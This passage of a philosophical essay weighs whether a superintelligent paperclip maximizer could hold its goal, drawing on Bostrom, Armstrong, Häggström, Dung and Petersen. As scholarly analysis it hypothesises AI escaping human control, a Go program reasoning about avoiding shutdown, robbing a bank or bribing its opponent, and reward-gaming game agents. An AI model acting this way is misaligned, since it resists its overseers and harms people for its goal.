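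Suppose this maximizer is negotiating a price for steel when an engineer from the mill tells it that paperclips are worthless. It asks what she means and sees that she is right by her standard. It considers whether to care about something else, decides not to, and tells her why. Then it pays the agreed price, although it could have cheated the mill. It has one lasting principle, reflects on its goal, obeys the universal law and understands what it is doing, all at the same time. The rescue planner could do the same when buying medicine.

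The richer standards are harder for any agent to combine, not only the maximizer. Smith's ideal agent has the greatest possible capacity to realize its desires, while Katsafanas thinks agents want to meet resistance. The more capable an agent becomes, the less resistance any particular end offers. The two standards are still compatible, because the agent can look for harder ends, as a good climber looks for steeper mountains. But it then has to choose some of its ends partly for their difficulty, while the best agent by Smith's measure would find nothing difficult.

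If an agent could meet all the richer standards, it would value its own agency and everyone else's, live by the moral law, enjoy difficulty and listen to other people's objections. It could still make paperclips for their own sake when those commitments left it time. Together, the standards would therefore rule out making paperclips as an agent's only final goal, but they would rule out saving lives as its only final goal too.

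### What exclusion would mean for orthogonality

Even if a constitutivist showed that the goal was defective, intelligent machines might still pursue it, just as people often do what they ought not to do. Bostrom warns that a system can fail demanding normative tests and still greatly influence the world.

Even if a constitutivist showed that no agent could have the goal of maximizing paperclips, a machine might still plan and build just as well without being an agent in her sense. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and beliefs alone can sometimes motivate. An intelligent agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override such beliefs, or it might never acquire them. Or a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires, in which case Bostrom suggests calling it an "optimization process".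 To show that nothing intelligent will pursue paperclips, a constitutivist would have to rule out this last case as well.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency in achieving goals, whatever goes on inside the system. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. So he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, but the restricted thesis still covers the goal of making paperclips.

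Armstrong starts from AIXI, an idealized program that is extremely good at maximizing whatever reward it receives. No real computer could run it, but he imagines asking such a program to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve a certain goal. Anyone who says that no efficient machine could have this goal has to say that even this designer would fail. They also have to say that a highly motivated human society would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

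This is persuasive if the question is whether something could be very good at making paperclips. But Armstrong also has a broad idea of what counts as having a goal. He says that if a system ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. By this test, a factory whose workers want only their wages might have the goal of making ice cream. A constitutivist can accept that all of Armstrong's machines are possible but deny that any of them is an agent with paperclips as its final goal. Accepting that they are possible is still enough to support his warning that AI designers can't rely on high intelligence to give a machine good goals.

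### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this use of "intelligence" is too narrow. They examine the argument that AI threatens human survival because superintelligent machines would escape human control and could have any goal. They say the claim about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the claim about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. On their reading, the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

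Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They accept that a purely instrumental machine could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they think it would have to think like the general before it could threaten human survival. For example, a program that plays the board game Go would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can realise such things couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

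Häggström replies that it could consider the idea. An intelligent agent can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing this. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program will correctly conclude that nothing is better than winning at Go. Likewise, the maximizer can ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, but its only criterion for deciding is the number of paperclips, and by that criterion it should nearly always keep its present goal.

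The example of the general supports Häggström more than Müller and Cannon. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has revised only a subordinate goal. Müller and Cannon have a better example in an adult playing chess with a young child, who decides to let the child win so that they both enjoy the game. The adult seems to discover what the game is for, but perhaps she wanted them both to enjoy it from the beginning.

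However, Häggström assumes that an agent's criterion for judging goals must come from the goals it already has. Constitutivists deny this, because they think every agent, just by being an agent, has a further standard by which it can find its present goal deficient. If Korsgaard's regress argument worked, for instance, the maximizer would have a criterion that didn't depend on paperclips. So Häggström's reply works against constitutivists only if the standards of agency are as empty as their critics say.

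Häggström makes a similar concession about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He says that if such truths exist, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them and act on them, a superintelligent maximizer would probably give up its goal. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is then somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind. He doubts that all these conditions hold, but doesn't claim to have refuted them.

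He adds Stuart Armstrong's idea of picturing an agent's final goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If the conditions about objective morality all hold, it can come to rest in only one place. There might also be an intermediate number of resting places. Smith's theory would fit this last case, since it allows any final goal as long as the agent also has the two desires Smith requires. But it wouldn't follow that agents tend to move towards the permitted goals, because people can be bound by a standard all their lives without getting any closer to meeting it.

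### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates moral ability from moral motivation. A superintelligent maximizer might write the best papers on ethics ever published and give excellent advice, yet have no wish to follow it. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, so it is compatible with the view that intelligence brings moral understanding. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no motive to change its goal to suit its moral opinions.

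Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung argues that this view doesn't imply that a machine with perfect moral knowledge would be good. Internalists already have to explain amoralists, people who seem to understand morality but don't care about it. They say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a real moral judgement, perhaps because he is only using the word as others use it. They can say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong while it turns everyone into paperclips.

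This is like declaring that the maximizer isn't an agent. The internalist might be right about what a moral judgement is, and the constitutivist might be right about what an agent is, but neither can use their account to predict what a capable machine will do.

Dung suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That could explain why people seem to change their final goals so often, even if superintelligent machines never would. He also points out that engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its reward from a function that somebody else has specified. Systems trained this way will pursue pointless rewards very competently. Some that learned to play video games have gone round in circles indefinitely because this earned points.

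Dung leaves open whether training could produce a system that can solve a wide range of real problems whatever the reward. Peter Railton, whom he discusses, suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests depend on each other. If Railton is right, paperclip maximizers might be very hard to build, but that wouldn't show that a maximizer violated any standard of agency. Similarly, even if nobody could learn chess without first learning to read, being illiterate wouldn't break the rules of chess.

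### From a vague goal to everyone's goals

Petersen does try to get from a formal standard to ethics. He thinks that coherence could lead even a paperclip maximizer to take everyone's interests into account, because "maximize paperclips" is much vaguer than it sounds. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. The steps are these:

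1. Programmers can't specify a goal of any complexity completely in advance, so a superintelligence has to learn what its final goal is.
2. It can do this only by making its possible goals and its beliefs about the world fit together.
3. Its goal must also fit the goals of its later selves. Since software can copy and divide itself, there is no sharp line between these and its other successors.
4. The same is true looking backwards. Its designers passed a goal on to it, so it has to make its own goal fit theirs.
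5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, so it has to find a goal that fits with everyone's. Reasoning in this way is more or less ethical reasoning.

Step 2 is meant to escape the dilemma about revising final goals. When Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than about money, he seems to have improved his final goals, not just changed them. Petersen suggests that coherence is substantive enough to guide such a change but too formal to count as a further goal. If so, an agent can be open to revising its final goals without losing its unity.

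But this helps an agent fill in a vague goal more than it helps an agent reject a clear one. The maximizer can study its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without wanting what they wanted. Similarly, a judge may read old parliamentary debates to interpret a law whose aims she doesn't share. Petersen thinks the maximizer would make only *useful* paperclips, because it would understand why people wanted them. That follows only if it treats their purposes as part of its goal, and not just as evidence of what "paperclip" means.

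Step 5 has the same weakness as Korsgaard's argument about selves without fixed boundaries. Even if there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, some people's goals may be clearly unrelated to the maximizer's. The maximizer could also make a large set of conflicting goals coherent by discarding every goal that interfered with making paperclips. Petersen rules this out by describing coherence reasoning as a process in which no group of thoughts is paramount. This is a sensible rule against dogmatism when applied to one person's opinions, but applying it to everybody's goals means that the maximizer must not favour its own, which is the impartiality a constitutivist was trying to derive.

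Petersen doesn't think the argument is conclusive. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also says the argument may not apply to a machine with a simple goal. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says people would then "still be in serious trouble".
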